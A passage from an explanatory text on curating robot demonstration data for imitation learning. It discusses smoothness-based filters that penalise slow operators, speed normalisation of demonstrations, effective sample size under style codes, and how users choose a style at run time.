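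They also tried giving the policy the outcome as an input instead of removing data. This policy trained on all the demonstrations and test runs, labelled as successes or failures, and reached 87.1% on the nut task, which is better than training on everything without labels but well below Demo-SCORE. A code for quality helps only to the extent that it separates harmful data from the rest, and these labels could not isolate the unreliable strategies because every original demonstration had succeeded.

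### Smooth movements and slow operators

Some filters measure how smooth a movement is, which can penalise people who work slowly. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested this on 300 successful demonstrations of a robot moving a can, given by six operators. Spectral arc length (SAL), a smoothness measure, ranked a demonstration from a better operator above one from a worse operator 95.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking shorter recordings higher did so 95.7% of the time, since the worse operators took 304 steps on average and the better ones 143. Among 40 recordings of similar length, SAL ranked the better operator's higher only 62.8% of the time, though this figure is imprecise because only seven of the recordings came from worse operators. A filter based on SAL would mostly discard slow demonstrations, whether the operator was clumsy or careful.

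Bassi then used 3,900 machine-generated recordings, each 150 steps long, of which 18.4% were successful. Another smoothness measure, trajectory-envelope distance (TED), penalises movements that stray from a smoothed version of the path. A policy cloned from the half with the better TED scores succeeded 24.0% of the time, compared with 36.0% for a random half and 89.2% for the successful recordings alone. Successful runs needed a large movement to grasp the can, while failed runs often hovered, which gave them better TED scores.

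The effect of removing a demonstration also evidently depends on which policy is trained on the rest. Choosing recordings with low jerk made no clear difference to the cloned policy, but it raised a diffusion policy's success rate from 11.6% to 21.2%. TED's poor results need confirmation, because Bassi worked alone and had to reimplement TED from its description.

### When variety itself harms training

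Protecting unusual demonstrations is worthwhile only if the policy can learn from the variety. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, treat differences in path as useful strategies and differences in speed as noise. If one operator moves from A to D in two seconds and another gets only as far as B in the same time, a policy that predicts fixed-length action chunks has two different targets for the same observation.

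One remedy keeps every demonstration and changes its speed but not its path. A network learns the average speed for each camera view. For each training example, a program then finds the segment of recorded movement whose total motion best matches this speed, and stretches or compresses it to the standard chunk length.

Shi and colleagues tested this on pouring water, folding shorts, making a sandwich and wiping a table. They applied the correction in pre-training, fine-tuning or both.

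| Correction applied to | Average score (0–1) |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0.46 |
| Pre-training only | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.50 |
| Both stages | 0.53 |

The full gain equaled the gain from 2.5 times as much pre-training data. In a separate fine-tuning test, the correction helped most when data were scarce. With 15 demonstrations, it raised the score from 0.35 to 0.52 on the sandwich task and from 0.38 to 0.53 on the table task.

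These results are good evidence that mixed speeds can harm training, but they don't by themselves show that mixed paths help. The correction keeps a careful operator's recordings at full weight but removes their slowness, which some users may want. A policy with speed as an input could avoid the conflicting training targets and let users choose the speed, though it would need enough examples at each speed. Shi and colleagues note that their correction is unsuitable for tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the action.

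Selecting data for variety has had modest results. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) reports that its method generally beat random removal on a standard robot benchmark and sometimes matched training on all the data. The method did worse than most filters that used information about quality or test runs. Its authors expect quality to matter more when good and bad demonstrations are mixed.

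### Fewer examples for each style

A style code divides the data. In the invented dataset, the "right" policy has 40 recordings instead of 100, and unequal weights reduce their value further. The effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

is roughly the number of equally weighted recordings that would give an equally precise average. It is about 25 for the right route, compared with 74 for the single weighted group. The policy can still learn shared behaviour, such as ordinary cruising, from everyone. But where styles never overlap, a rare style has only its own recordings to learn from.

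Small groups also have unreliable averages. The returns on the right route have a standard deviation of 2, so an average over four randomly chosen recordings has a standard error of about 1. An error of that size multiplies every weight in the group by 1.65 or 0.61. If a group has only one recording, the group mean is that recording's return, so its weight is always 1. A clumsy driver with a style code of their own would therefore never lose influence, and if every driver had one, return weighting would become plain cloning. Each code has to be broad enough to include both good and bad driving in the same style.

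The amount of data that can be removed without hurting performance depends on the task. Agia and colleagues found that about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for a simple lifting task, while removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on the nut task. Even when they removed the demonstrations labelled as lowest in quality first, success fell on two of three simulated tasks. But on a harder two-armed task, policies trained on less than a third of the data did better than those trained on all of it. A poor demonstration of a rare style may be worth keeping if it covers states that no good demonstration reaches.

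None of these robot studies compared filtering across the whole dataset with filtering within each style. The box data would suit such a test because the two strategies are easy to label and each could include some poor demonstrations.

### Choosing a style at run time

After training, someone has to choose the code. With the route code, the policy gets a return of 10 for "left" and 7.52 for "right". Sampling the code at its frequency in the data gives an average return of 9.01, below the 9.70 from the weighted policy without a code. A benchmark that reports only average return would therefore rank the policy that ignores style higher. If the user always picks the code with the highest return, the car always goes left, and the right-route drivers have no visible effect, however much weight they had in training.

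It can still make sense to take the right-hand route, since a passenger may prefer it or the left-hand one may be closed. The ranking can also change after training, as it did when sliding the box stopped working. A policy with a separate code for each strategy could, in principle, have switched to pick-and-place without retraining, but only if someone had noticed the failures and 40 demonstrations had been enough to learn from.

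A skill code is harder to detect by measuring return, because its "skilled" setting earns 9.78 and a user can remove the clumsy drivers' influence by never running the "clumsy" setting. But the skilled setting takes the right route only 11% of the time, compared with a quarter of the skilled drivers, and no setting lets the user choose that route.
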